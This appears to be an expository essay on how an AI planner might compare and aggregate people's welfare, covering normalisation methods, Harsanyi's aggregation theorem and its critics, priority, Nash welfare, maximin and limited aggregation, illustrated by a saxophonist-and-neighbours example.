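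Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes. Dana finds one of them terrible and the other nine equally good, while Eli finds five bad and five good. Scaling their welfare to equal ranges makes the gap between bad and good 1 for both of them. On that scale, the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3 for Dana and √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5 for Eli, so scaling both to a variance of 1 makes the gap 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 for Dana and 1/0.5 = 2 for Eli. Equal variance therefore gives more weight to Dana's preference for avoiding the one outcome she dreads than to Eli's preferences, which apply to more decisions.

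The choice of distance is open to dispute. Measuring it by the largest single gap gives equal ranges again. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer variance because a separate argument, based on voting power, also supports it. But giving each person a fair share of influence is not the same as measuring their welfare accurately, and the being with the cookies also gets its full share under this rule. Equal variance is easier to defend as a fair procedure for people who can't agree on a scale than as a measure of how much each of them has at stake.

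### Whose life would you rather have?

Preference theorists can also ask people to compare lives directly. For example, they might ask someone whether they would rather be the saxophonist, with the saxophonist's tastes, on a silent evening, or a neighbour, with the neighbour's tastes, on a noisy one. Philosophers call preferences of this kind extended preferences. Harsanyi proposed this approach in the 1950s, and Adler (2014), in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons*, builds on it.

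We can use gambles to turn these answers into units. Suppose Priya is about to become either the saxophonist or a neighbour, and must choose between music and silence before she learns which. She chooses music if her chance of being the saxophonist is one in 100, and silence if it is one in 10,000. If she is indifferent at one in 834, she judges the saxophonist's gain to be 833 times a neighbour's loss, about the ratio of 50 to 0.06.

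This would provide a common scale if everyone gave the same answers. Harsanyi thought that they ultimately would. Causes such as genes and upbringing make people's tastes differ, and a full enough description of each life could include those causes. The philosopher John Broome replied that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. A monk and a banker might agree on every fact about two lives, including what shaped them, and still disagree about which is better to live, because their upbringings gave them different values.

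An AI would therefore have to combine conflicting answers. If it counts one life as at least as good as another only when everyone agrees, a single well-informed person who thinks education is a curse can prevent a life with more education from counting as better. In a country of any size, almost every pair of lives would become incomparable.

Greaves and Lederman prove that this problem is hard to escape. Their "Spinelessness Theorem" applies to any rule that meets four main conditions:

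- If everyone prefers one life to another, it is the better life.
- The rule doesn't favour particular people.
- If life A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- The comparison between two lives depends only on how people rank those two, whatever they think of a third.

If people's preferences can vary enough, every such rule gives each person a veto. When one person prefers A to B, the rule can't rank B above A, even if everyone else prefers B. Allowing some lives to be incomparable doesn't remove the veto, because the theorem doesn't require the rule to compare them all. Nor does using utilities from gambles instead of rankings, as long as the last condition still holds.

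They recommend giving up that condition, the "independence of irrelevant alternatives", because they know of no good argument for it here. The Kemeny–Young rule, for example, doesn't satisfy it. The rule compares each possible ranking with every person's own ranking, counts the pairs they order differently, and chooses the ranking with the lowest total. Suppose two people rank three lives ABC and a third ranks them BCA. ABC scores 2 because it conflicts with the third person's ranking on two pairs. BCA scores 4 because it conflicts with each of the other two people's rankings on two pairs. Every other ranking scores at least 3, so ABC wins and nobody has a veto.

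A ranking still has no units, so Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a similar rule that works with utilities, though they don't supply one. In a companion paper, they argue that extended preferences fail for other reasons. A theory based on extended preferences must override some people's preferences about their own lives, leave most lives incomparable, or say that rational preferences always match the facts about well-being. The last option is circular, like explaining 1 + 1 = 2 by what rational people believe and then defining rational people as those who get arithmetic right. Greaves and Lederman think preference theorists would do better to build a scale from the structure of each person's preferences, as the equal-ranges method does, or to treat strength of desire as a basic fact that can be compared between people.

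### Noticeable steps of pleasure

Hedonists can look for a unit in pleasure itself. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting the smallest increases in pleasure that a person can notice, and assumed as a first principle that these are equal for everyone. There is a smallest noticeable increase because people's senses are limited. Ng points out that someone who likes two spoons of sugar in their coffee can't taste the difference between 2 and 1.9999 spoons.

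Ng derives Edgeworth's principle from the assumption that a group is better off if half its members notice an improvement and the other half notice no loss. For example, a group of four could undergo two changes, in steps just too small to notice.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Both together | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

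Each change is exactly on the border between making the group better off and making it worse off, so neither alters the group's welfare. Together they take two steps from person 4 and give two to person 1. A step must therefore count the same for both, and the same argument works for any other pair.

Anyone who gives priority to the badly off will reject Ng's assumption, because it takes no account of who gains. Also, someone who notices more differences in pleasure may not feel more pleasure. Suppose a wine expert can distinguish forty levels of pleasure between a bad glass and a good one, and a casual drinker can distinguish four. Measured in Edgeworth's unit, the expert gains ten times as much from moving to the good glass, though the expert may only be better at judging much the same pleasure. Ng could reply that a difference nobody can notice is not a difference in pleasure. That may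 explain why noticeable steps are the smallest differences that count, but not why they are all the same size.

Brain measurements might eventually help us compare people's welfare. Greaves and Lederman observe that a hedonist can base comparisons on similarities between brain states. But researchers would have to calibrate a scanner against people's reports, which requires knowing that one person's "eight out of ten" means the same as another's. Shared biology makes this a reasonable guess for two humans, but it gives less guidance about beings with very different brains. Tomasik thinks some weighting by brain capacity may be necessary for such beings, though he is unsure how much.

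### What each theory has to supply

A hedonist believes that a common quantity, pleasure, already exists and that the difficulty is measuring it. On this view, giving everyone's scale the same range is inaccurate whenever people differ in how much they can feel. A preference theorist usually has to construct a common quantity, and unless strength of desire is itself comparable between people, there may be no fact about which construction is correct.

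Objective-list theorists can compare people's circumstances without knowing their mental states. On their view, an hour of lost sleep is a similar loss for two neighbours, whether or not they complain. But the theorists lack weights for unlike goods such as sleep and music. Suppose a season of playing counts as 100 for achievement and 1,000 neighbours lose rest. If each neighbour's lost rest counts as 0.05, the total is 100 − 50 = +50, but if it counts as 0.2, the total is 100 − 200 = −100.

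### Enormous utilities and exaggerated ones

On an unlimited scale, a single being with a million units at stake outweighs a thousand others who would lose 900 each. Under equal ranges, it can have at most 1 at stake, so two people with 0.6 each can outweigh it. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention fairness as a reason to scale down such a "utility monster". The same limit would apply to super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do.

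This protection disadvantages people who really do feel more. Suppose Rosa's welfare can vary by 200 units and Tom's by 100, and a single dose of medicine would give Rosa 80 units or Tom 50. If both ranges are scaled to 1, Rosa would gain 0.4 and Tom 0.5, so Tom gets the medicine. If Rosa's range is wider because her illness can hurt so much more, this seems more like ignoring her pain than being fair. An AI could shrink only the ranges that are far wider than a normal human's, but it would then have to compare how wide people's ranges really are, and equal ranges were supposed to avoid that comparison.

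Any scale that relies on what people report also gives them a reason to exaggerate. If each neighbour says that quiet is worth 0.001 of their range instead of 0.0005, the total falls from +0.4 to −0.1 and the music stops. No AI could reliably detect a lie that small. Equal ranges limit each person's claim to 1, which restrains a single liar much better than a crowd. If all 1,000 neighbours say that silence is their best possible outcome and music their worst, and the person who wants music says the reverse, the total is 1 − 1,000 and the rule becomes a majority vote again.

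*Intertheoretic utility comparison* reports that, unless one party dictates the result, any way of setting the scales that avoids outcomes everyone could improve on can be manipulated by lying. Designers can make exaggeration expensive by measuring what people are willing to pay, but Tomasik notes that this gives the richest people the most weight. Chat-model developers usually ask only which of two options a person prefers, so people can't exaggerate how strongly they feel, but the developers don't learn how strongly they feel either.

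## Rules for adding up welfare

Developers who record only which of two answers people prefer have the kind of information that the economist Kenneth Arrow studied in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Arrow's theorem is about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. No such rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
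- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Arrow's set-up leaves out how strongly people prefer an option and how one person's gain compares with another's. In the square, a rule of this kind would use the fact that 1,000 people prefer silence and one prefers music, but not the 0.06 or the 50. Information about strength doesn't help much by itself. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each person has a numerical scale but nobody can compare the scales, one person still dictates the result. Amartya Sen showed that more rules become possible once the planner can make some comparisons between people.

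### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, arrived at a definite form of rule by considering choices under risk. His aggregation theorem makes three assumptions about a group of people and a planner, which here is the AI:

- Each person's preferences among gambles obey expected utility theory, meaning the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
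- The planner's preferences obey it too.
- The planner respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner, and if someone prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the planner prefers it as well.

It follows that the planner ranks gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

where the weights a₁ to aₙ are positive and b is a constant that makes no difference to any decision.

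Addition is not one of the assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) derive it from them in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, with a proof for two people. Suppose these are the saxophonist and one neighbour. Each person's scale runs from 0 for their worst life to 1 for their best. The planner's scale runs from 0, when both have their worst lives, to 1, when both have their best. Let V(s, n) be the planner's value for an outcome in which the saxophonist's utility is s and the neighbour's is n.

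1. Consider two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives the saxophonist s and the neighbour n, and tails gives both of them 0. In the second, heads gives the saxophonist s and the neighbour 0, while tails gives the saxophonist 0 and the neighbour n.
2. The saxophonist has a half chance of s in both tosses, and the neighbour has a half chance of n. Both people are therefore indifferent, so the planner must be too.
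3. The planner values a gamble at its expected value, so ½V(s, n) + ½ × 0 = ½V(s, 0) + ½V(0, n). Doubling both sides gives V(s, n) = V(s, 0) + V(0, n).
4. The saxophonist is indifferent between s for certain and a gamble that gives the best life with probability s and the worst otherwise, because that is how the scale works. The neighbour has 0 either way. The planner must again be indifferent, so V(s, 0) = s × V(1, 0). By the same reasoning, V(0, n) = n × V(0, 1).
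5. Writing a for V(1, 0) and c for V(0, 1) gives V(s, n) = as + cn.

This proof assumes that any life for the saxophonist can be combined with any life for the neighbour. Harsanyi relied on the same assumption without stating it. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes his original proof as mistaken, but later authors supplied several sound ones. Some of these don't need the assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. For example, if two neighbours have identical preferences, the planner can move weight from one to the other without changing any decision.

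Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights, so two AIs can both satisfy its assumptions and reach opposite decisions. With the equal ranges used earlier and 1,000 neighbours, an AI that gives everyone a weight of 1 gets a total of 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 and allows the music. An AI that counts each neighbour twice as much as the saxophonist gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 and forbids it.

In 1955 Harsanyi accepted that different observers could choose different weights. He later proposed choosing utility scales that make the weights equal. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, object that none of his assumptions justifies this. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. This puts everyone on the same scale, but it assumes that the planner can compare people's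 levels.

According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, alignment researchers often cite the theorem to justify having an AI maximise people's combined preferences. If one accepts its assumptions, the theorem is a good argument for using some weighted sum. But it doesn't determine how much weight each person's preferences should get, which is what the people in the square disagree about.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

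Sen and Weymark raise a different objection. Utilitarians want to add up welfare, but Harsanyi's utilities may not measure it, because people's choices among gambles may not reveal their welfare.

Suppose everyone is indifferent between a life with welfare 25 and a coin toss between lives with welfare 0 and 100. The square root of welfare fits this choice, because √25 = 5 is halfway between √0 = 0 and √100 = 10. If the square root also fits people's other choices, Harsanyi's theorem leads the planner to add up square roots of welfare. Two people with 5 each then count for √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47, while one person with 10 and another with 0 count for √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16, although total welfare is 10 in both cases. Unlike a plain utilitarian, the planner gives priority to the worse off.

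The theorem therefore ties the treatment of inequality to the treatment of risk. To derive a simple sum of welfare from it, Harsanyi also needs Bernoulli's hypothesis, the premise that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when its expected welfare is higher. This implies that a coin toss between welfare levels of 0 and 100 is as good for someone as a guaranteed 50, which few people would accept about their own lives.

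Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, replies that the objection assumes welfare already had a definite numerical scale. People could say that one life was better than another, but perhaps nothing determined whether the gain from 20 to 45 was as large as the gain from 45 to 70. Similarly, a box "twice the size" of another could have twice its length or twice its volume. If nothing determined how the gains compared, Harsanyi was entitled to choose the scale on which expected welfare guides choices among gambles. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that a related reply by John Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds the reply inadequate as a normative argument.

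Some other ways of putting numbers on welfare assume that it is right to add welfare across people. For example, health economists sometimes ask how many people would have to get a small improvement to match one person's large one. The answers measure welfare only if that assumption is correct.

Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They hold that Sen's argument shows these utilities might not measure welfare, but that we would need a separate argument to show that they don't. Greaves's reply works best for preference theorists, who usually have to construct a scale anyway. It is less convincing for hedonists who think that pleasure comes in real amounts. On their view, if playing gives the saxophonist 50 units of pleasure, the saxophonist's attitude to gambling can't change that, so these hedonists still need Bernoulli's hypothesis.

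### Diamond's coin toss

Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the second assumption, that the planner should obey expected utility theory. Suppose two equally deserving saxophonists want the only evening slot in the square. The AI can give it to the first or toss a coin. If giving the slot to either would be equally good, both results of the toss have the same value, v, and the toss is worth ½v + ½v = v. An AI that obeys expected utility theory must therefore rank tossing the coin and picking the first saxophonist equally. Many people would say the toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

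Harsanyi replied in 1975 that if fairness requires a coin toss, it seems to require another as soon as the first has produced a winner, and so on for ever. He also asked why a bureaucrat's lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery" that already distributes talents and circumstances.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, developed an alternative theorem to answer him. They keep expected utility for individuals and keep unanimity, but they require the planner to prefer a coin toss between two equally good options whenever people disagree about which option they want. With a further symmetry condition, this leads to a formula containing squares and products of utilities. A simple version for two people is

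W = k(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂

where k is at least 0 and less than 1, and u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities. If the slot is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, giving it to the first saxophonist scores k. The toss gives each person an expected utility of ½ and scores k/2 + ½, which is higher. With k = 0.5, the scores are 0.5 and 0.75. As k approaches 1, the advantage of the toss disappears and the rule becomes equivalent to the plain sum.

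They answer Harsanyi's first reply by arguing that the planner should remember the toss. They imagine two people who toss a coin for good health, worth 10 to the winner, and share two units of money. One unit is worth 2 to either person and both units are worth 3. The planner maximises the product of their expected utilities. Before the toss, the best plan is to give each person one unit. Each then has an expected utility of (12 + 2)/2 = 7, and the product is 49. Giving both units to the loser would reduce the product to 6.5 × 6.5 = 42.25.

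Suppose the first person wins. A planner who started afresh would now break the plan and give the loser all the money, because 10 × 3 = 30 is more than 12 × 2 = 24. Epstein and Segal's planner instead takes into account the chance the loser had, by maximising u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂. Keeping to the plan then scores 172, compared with 156 for breaking it.

That seems a good answer, since someone who loses a fair toss has no right to another. The reply about nature's lottery is harder to answer. Epstein and Segal accept that a second lottery may be unnecessary if nature's was fair, but their theorem doesn't determine when the planner should start tracking people's chances. It therefore can't settle whether a saxophonist born without much talent has already had a fair chance.

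Defenders of expected utility can also count unfair treatment as part of the outcome. If the losing saxophonist is wronged by never having had a chance, an AI that adds up welfare has a reason to toss the coin. This saves the theory, but the AI has to assign a number to how bad that wrong is.

### When people hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem also requires everyone to agree about the probabilities. In a case adapted from Mongin and Pivato, the saxophonist would gain 20 from a festival in the square if the day is dry and lose 22 if it rains. A café owner with indoor tables would gain 20 if it rains and lose 22 if the day is dry. The saxophonist thinks there is a 60% chance of dry weather, and the café owner thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Each expects to gain 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 22 = 3.2, so both want the festival. But whatever the weather, one of them will gain 20 and the other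 will lose 22, so total welfare will fall by 2.

Mongin calls such agreement "spurious unanimity". The two people disagree about the weather and about which weather is good for them, and the disagreements cancel out. He proved in 1995 that when two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, a planner who obeys expected utility theory can't always respect unanimity.

In 2004 Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that the planner should respect unanimity only about gambles whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The planner then adds up people's utilities and averages their probabilities. Mongin and Pivato point out that averaging can discard information. Suppose three possibilities have probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One person learns that the third is false and another learns that the first is false. Together they know that the second is true, but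 averaging their revised probabilities gives it a probability of only about 0.04. Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, argue that spurious unanimity can cause problems even when people share the same set of plausible probabilities.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) respect unanimity and give up fixed weights instead. They consider an AI that serves several principals, which may be people, companies or states. In their example, Alice and Bob will share a cake, and each gets 20 units of utility from half of it and 30 from all of it. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, compared with 20 from an equal split. They both prefer this bet, but no AI that maximises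 a sum of their utilities with fixed weights would carry it out.

A plan is Pareto optimal if no other plan would make one principal better off without making another worse off. Critch and Russell prove that an AI must shift the weights it gives its principals if its plan is to be Pareto optimal by their own beliefs. The AI assesses each principal's prospects using that principal's beliefs, and it multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what the AI has observed.

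Suppose two principals start with equal weights of 0.5. One gives an event a probability of 0.8, the other gives it 0.2, and the event happens. Multiplying each principal's weight by the probability they gave yields 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Dividing both by their total of 0.5 gives new weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the same thing happens again, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, and the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06.

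This could make sharing an AI more attractive to two states that might otherwise race to build their own, which is the case Critch hopes to help with. Both would understand the bet and accept it in advance. The theorem assumes that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree.

The rule looks much worse for a public service. A neighbour who makes two bad predictions about festival crowds would lose nearly all influence over how much sleep they get, though they need as much as before. The cake bet is also a case of spurious unanimity, because it produces 30 units whatever the colour, while an equal split produces 40. An AI working for a town should probably use the best available forecast for everyone and not change people's weights.

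### Priority, Nash welfare and maximin

Someone who rejects the plain sum has several other rules to choose from. In the table, w₁ to wₙ are people's welfare levels.

| Rule | What the AI maximises | Comparisons between people |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ | Gains and losses |
| Priority to the worse off | √w₁ + √w₂ + … + √wₙ, or another function that flattens as welfare rises | Gains, losses and levels, with a meaningful zero |
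| Nash welfare | (w₁ − d₁) × (w₂ − d₂) × … × (wₙ − dₙ), where each d is that person's welfare in some bad fallback outcome | None, but everyone needs a fallback |
| Maximin | The smallest of w₁, w₂, …, wₙ | Levels only |

Minimising inequality alone would be a mistake, and none of these rules does so. Hall and colleagues note that costs of 3 each for two people score better on the Gini index, a common measure of inequality, than costs of 1 and 2, although both people are worse off.

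Playing raises the saxophonist's welfare from 20 to 70 and lowers each neighbour's from 60 to 59.94. Under every rule except maximin, the AI is indifferent when the number of neighbours equals the saxophonist's gain divided by one neighbour's loss. Nash welfare is easier to compare by adding logarithms than by multiplying a thousand numbers, and both methods favour the same option. The fallback here is a welfare of 0 for everyone.

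| Rule | Saxophonist's gain | Each neighbour's loss | Gain ÷ loss | Neighbours needed to forbid playing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 70 − 20 = 50 | 60 − 59.94 = 0.06 | 833.3 | 834 |
| Priority (square roots) | √70 − √20 = 3.8945 | √60 − √59.94 = 0.003874 | 1,005.3 | 1,006 |
| Nash welfare (logarithms) | ln 70 − ln 20 = 1.25276 | ln 60 − ln 59.94 = 0.0010005 | 1,252.1 | 1,253 |
| Maximin | The lowest level rises from 20 to 59.94 | Irrelevant, because a neighbour is never the worst off while the saxophonist is at 20 | None | No number is enough |

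With the original thousand neighbours, an AI that adds up welfare forbids the music, while an AI that follows any of the other three rules allows it. Under the square-root rule, six more neighbours would reverse the decision.

The rules also require different comparisons of welfare. Suppose the AI has the saxophonist's units wrong and all the saxophonist's figures should be ten times as large. The sum then forbids the music only if there are at least 8,334 neighbours. The threshold under Nash welfare is still 1,253, because going from 200 to 700 multiplies the saxophonist's welfare by 3.5, just as going from 20 to 70 does. Adding 40 to everyone's welfare doesn't change the sum's threshold, but it lowers the square-root threshold from 1,006 to 914. An AI that uses square roots therefore needs the correct zero point. The square-root formula also doesn't work for lives with welfare below zero,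 though other functions that flatten in a similar way do.

A designer who gives priority to the worse off must decide how much priority to give them. Maximising the sum of −1/w, which favours the worse off more strongly than using square roots does, raises the figure to 2,141. No theorem determines the right curve, and people's judgements about cases probably won't determine an exact one either.

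Harsanyi's theorem is also the basis of an objection to priority. Suppose two people can each have a welfare of 49 for certain, or toss a coin that gives one of them 100 and the other 0. Each person's expected welfare from the toss is 50, so if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true, the toss is better for both. The square-root rule scores the certain outcome at 7 + 7 = 14 and the toss at 10 + 0 = 10, so an AI following the rule would choose the certain outcome even though the toss is better for each of them. A defender of priority can reply that the toss is sure to leave one person with nothing, and that the AI should care about how people's lives go, not just about their prospects. This reply is reasonable, but it requires rejecting Harsanyi's version of unanimity even when everyone agrees about the probabilities.

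Nash welfare is useful when people's scales can't be compared. Engineers already use a closely related rule, proportional fairness, to share capacity on the internet. But the rule doesn't account for differences in how much people have at stake. If the saxophonist's true figures were 2 and 7 instead of 20 and 70, a gain of 5 would still outweigh the losses of 1,252 neighbours. The result also depends on the fallback outcome. If everyone would have a welfare of 10 in that outcome, it takes 1,493 neighbours to forbid the music. Someone has to choose the fallback, and in a dispute about a public square, each side would have a reason to argue for a different one.

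Maximin protects whoever is worst off, no matter how much everyone else loses. It would allow the saxophonist to play even if playing raised the saxophonist's welfare only from 20 to 20.01 and lowered every neighbour's from 60 to 21. If one sick neighbour had a welfare of 15 and the music lowered it to 14.94, maximin would forbid the playing, however much it meant to the saxophonist. John Rawls, who made the principle famous, applied it to the basic institutions of a society, where a bad result can ruin someone's whole life, but it is much less plausible as a rule for setting timetables.

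A more moderate rule, which Hall and colleagues include among those that need both levels and units, combines average welfare with the welfare of the worst-off person. Suppose the average has a weight of 99.8% and the worst-off person 0.2%. The music raises the lowest level by 39.94, which adds about 0.08 to the score. It lowers average welfare by at most 0.06, so the rule allows it however many neighbours there are. Under the sum, the square-root rule and Nash welfare, enough neighbours can outweigh the saxophonist, however little each of them loses.

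## Whether many small benefits can outweigh one strong claim

T. M. Scanlon denies that enough small losses must outweigh a large one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he imagines Jones, a technician who has an accident in a television station during a World Cup match. In Rethink Priorities' version of the case, from *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, exposed wires are giving Jones very painful shocks, and freeing him would interrupt the broadcast for ten minutes. Even if each viewer's loss were only a millionth of Jones's gain, a billion viewers would together lose a thousand times as much as he would gain. An AI that adds up welfare would leave him there, but Scanlon thinks we should free him however many people are watching.

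Scanlon's argument rests on contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that permits it. People may object to a principle only on their own behalf. A viewer can object to missing ten minutes of football so that Jones can be rescued, and Jones can object to being left in agony. No one can object on the basis of a billion viewers' combined disappointment, because no one experiences it. Scanlon therefore compares Jones's objection with each viewer's separately, and Jones's is always stronger.

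Philosophers call the idea behind this the separateness of persons. One person can sensibly accept pain at the dentist to have healthy teeth later. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians extend this reasoning to a whole society, as if it were one person. Nozick similarly argued that no larger being both suffers Jones's pain and enjoys the viewers' pleasure, so their pleasure doesn't compensate him.

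That is true, but a utilitarian can agree that Jones gets no compensation and still think the viewers' pleasure justifies leaving him. The essay *Only Aggregationists Respect the Separateness of Persons* argues the reverse, that anyone who won't move from what is good for each person to what is good overall is refusing to care about more than one person at once. This is persuasive when the harms are equal, since each death is as bad for the person who dies, but it is harder to accept in Jones's case, where the harms are unequal.

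### Refusing to count at all

John Taurek went further than Scanlon in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Suppose a drug can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would toss a coin, because none of the six stands to lose more than their own life.

*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* develops an existing argument that some properties, such as weight, add up across people, while others don't. Two slow runners, for example, don't have a combined sprinting ability to compare with Usain Bolt's. The paper suggests that the moral importance of what happens to people is like sprinting ability or curiosity, partly because it depends on each person's point of view. The analogy is ingenious, but the paper also acknowledges that a thousand deaths may seem disastrous when a single death doesn't. Few people would want an ambulance service to toss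 a coin when choosing between saving one person and saving many.

Scanlon rejects Taurek's conclusion. If an AI can save either one person or two, and it tosses a coin, the second of the two can object that the AI is acting as if that person weren't there. So the numbers matter even without adding claims together. Rethink Priorities thinks the same reasoning could justify saving enough people from paraplegia instead of one from death, because each extra person needs some acknowledgement.

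### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation is the view that small claims can add up against a large one only if each is large enough to be relevant to it. Scanlon suggests something like this, and Voorhoeve gives it a definite form. An AI would apply it in four steps:

1. Work out the strength of each person's claim.
2. Compare each claim with the strongest claim on the other side.
3. Discard any claim that is too weak in that comparison.
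4. Add up the strengths of the remaining claims and choose the option with the larger total.

Voorhoeve decides which claims are too weak to count against a stronger one by imagining someone who must choose between helping themselves and helping a stranger. Someone who could use their own medicine to save either themselves from paraplegia or a stranger from death may keep it. Giving it away would be admirable, but people may show some extra concern for themselves. They may not let a stranger die to avoid a headache. Paraplegia is therefore relevant when weighed against death, and enough cases of it can outweigh one death, but no number of headaches can.

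In a survey of 532 people that Voorhoeve reports, 64% thought that some number of paraplegias could outweigh a young adult's death but that no number of headaches could. Another 31% thought that neither could, and only 4% thought that both could. Most respondents were philosophy students or subscribers to a philosophy mailing list, so the survey is weak evidence of what the general public thinks.

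Voorhoeve also cites Oregon's 1990 plan for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. Officials ranked tooth capping above treatment for life-threatening appendicitis because they judged it more cost-effective, and the public was outraged. This outrage fits limited aggregation, but it also fits maximin, or a belief that the officials had put too low a value on a life.

In the square, the saxophonist would gain 50 and each neighbour would lose 0.06, or 0.12% as much. A neighbour could hardly justify denying a stranger such a large benefit to avoid such a small irritation. The AI therefore discards every neighbour's claim at the third step and allows the music, whether there are a thousand neighbours or a billion. However, Voorhoeve developed the view for naturally occurring harms, and the neighbours could object that the saxophonist would be causing theirs.

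This decision doesn't require very accurate measurement. If we leave aside how well off each person is, and the AI discards claims less than a tenth as strong as the strongest opposing claim, it could have overestimated the saxophonist's gain by a factor of 80 and still be right to discard the neighbours' claims. Near the cutoff, however, a small error can change the decision. If each neighbour lost 4.99, the AI would ignore even a thousand of them, with a total loss of 4,990, but if each lost 5.01, ten neighbours would be enough to stop the music.

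*Relevance and Nonbinary Choices* (Mann, 2022) describes Alec Walen's proposal for avoiding this jump. A claim's weight could fall gradually to zero as the opposing claim gets stronger. For example, if the weight rose evenly from zero at a loss of 5 to full at a loss of 50, it would take about 45,000 neighbours losing 5.01 each to stop the music. The designer would still have to choose where the weight reaches zero.

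*Foundations for Non-Aggregative Ethics* raises a more basic difficulty. Suppose a broadcast starts a few minutes late for 10¹⁰⁰ people, and nobody gains from the delay. If this matters enormously, our intuitions about small harms are unreliable, so we shouldn't trust them when they favour Jones. If it matters very little, people's interests don't seem to add up at all. A defender of Jones's claim can reply by distinguishing, as Tomlin does, between how bad an outcome is and whom we ought to help. The delay could be terrible in total, yet preventing it could still fail to justify leaving Jones on the wires.

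### From headaches to death by small steps

Critics of limited aggregation often try to connect the smallest harms to the largest through harms in between. In Mann's example, an AI can save one person from death, 100 people from serious injury or a million people from headaches. Suppose that 100 serious injuries outweigh one death and 1,000 headaches outweigh one serious injury, but headaches are irrelevant to death.

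| Choice between two options | What limited aggregation recommends |
|---|---|
| One death or 100 serious injuries | Prevent the injuries |
| 100 serious injuries or a million headaches | Prevent the headaches |
| One death or a million headaches | Prevent the death |

Suppose a view holds that many headaches outweigh several serious injuries and that those injuries outweigh one death, but that the death outweighs the headaches. Every option then loses to another. A utilitarian would say that the first two judgments imply that the headaches outweigh the death. If the step from death to serious injury looks doubtful, a critic of the view can add intermediate harms until each step is small.

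Defenders reply that even if we ought to choose one option over a second, and the second over a third, it doesn't follow that we ought to choose the first over the third. Tomlin points out that even utilitarians can accept this. Suppose giving a prize to Ada would please the public most, then Bea, then Cara, but Cara would be devastated to lose to Ada in particular. A utilitarian might choose Ada over Bea, Bea over Cara, and Cara over Ada. The example helps defenders only if the presence of a dying person also changes what is morally at stake, as they believe it does.

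Under Voorhoeve's rule, an AI that can prevent either the death, the injuries or the headaches should prevent the injuries. The possible death makes the headaches irrelevant, and the injuries outweigh the death. But if the AI learns that it can't save the dying person, it should prevent the headaches. It would therefore have to find out whether it could save someone it wasn't going to save in either case.

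Voorhoeve argues that in ordinary morality, too, an option nobody chooses can affect which other options are permissible. Suppose you would rather live alone than put up an asylum seeker in your spare room, and you are entitled to refuse. Then an old friend asks to stay, and you have promised to let them. You may not break the promise just to be alone, but you may break it to house the asylum seeker. The friend's request therefore rules out living alone, even if you end up housing the asylum seeker instead. If an AI reasoned this way, whoever writes its list of options could change its decision by adding one that it will reject.

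Another problem arises when people in the same group have claims of different strengths. In one of Tomlin's cases, ten people facing severe impairment narrowly outweigh one person facing death. Someone facing mild impairment then joins the dying person, and a billion people facing mild impairment join the other ten. If the AI compares each claim with the strongest on the other side, it counts the one mild impairment because the strongest opposing claim is a severe impairment, but discards the billion because the strongest claim opposing them is a death. The one extra claim can therefore change the decision in favour of the dying person.

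*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart, 2024) suggests first matching claims with the closest relevant claims on the other side. The single mild impairment then cancels against one of the billion, and the ten severe impairments still outweigh the death. This seems right, but the method has a drawback when an AI combines decisions it could have made separately. Suppose that five lost limbs outweigh a death, and a thousand lost fingers outweigh 100 cases of paraplegia. If the AI decides the two cases separately, it saves the limbs and the fingers. If it must choose between saving all the limbs and fingers and preventing the death and all the paraplegias, the paraplegias cancel the limbs, the fingers are irrelevant to the death, and the AI prevents the death and paraplegias.

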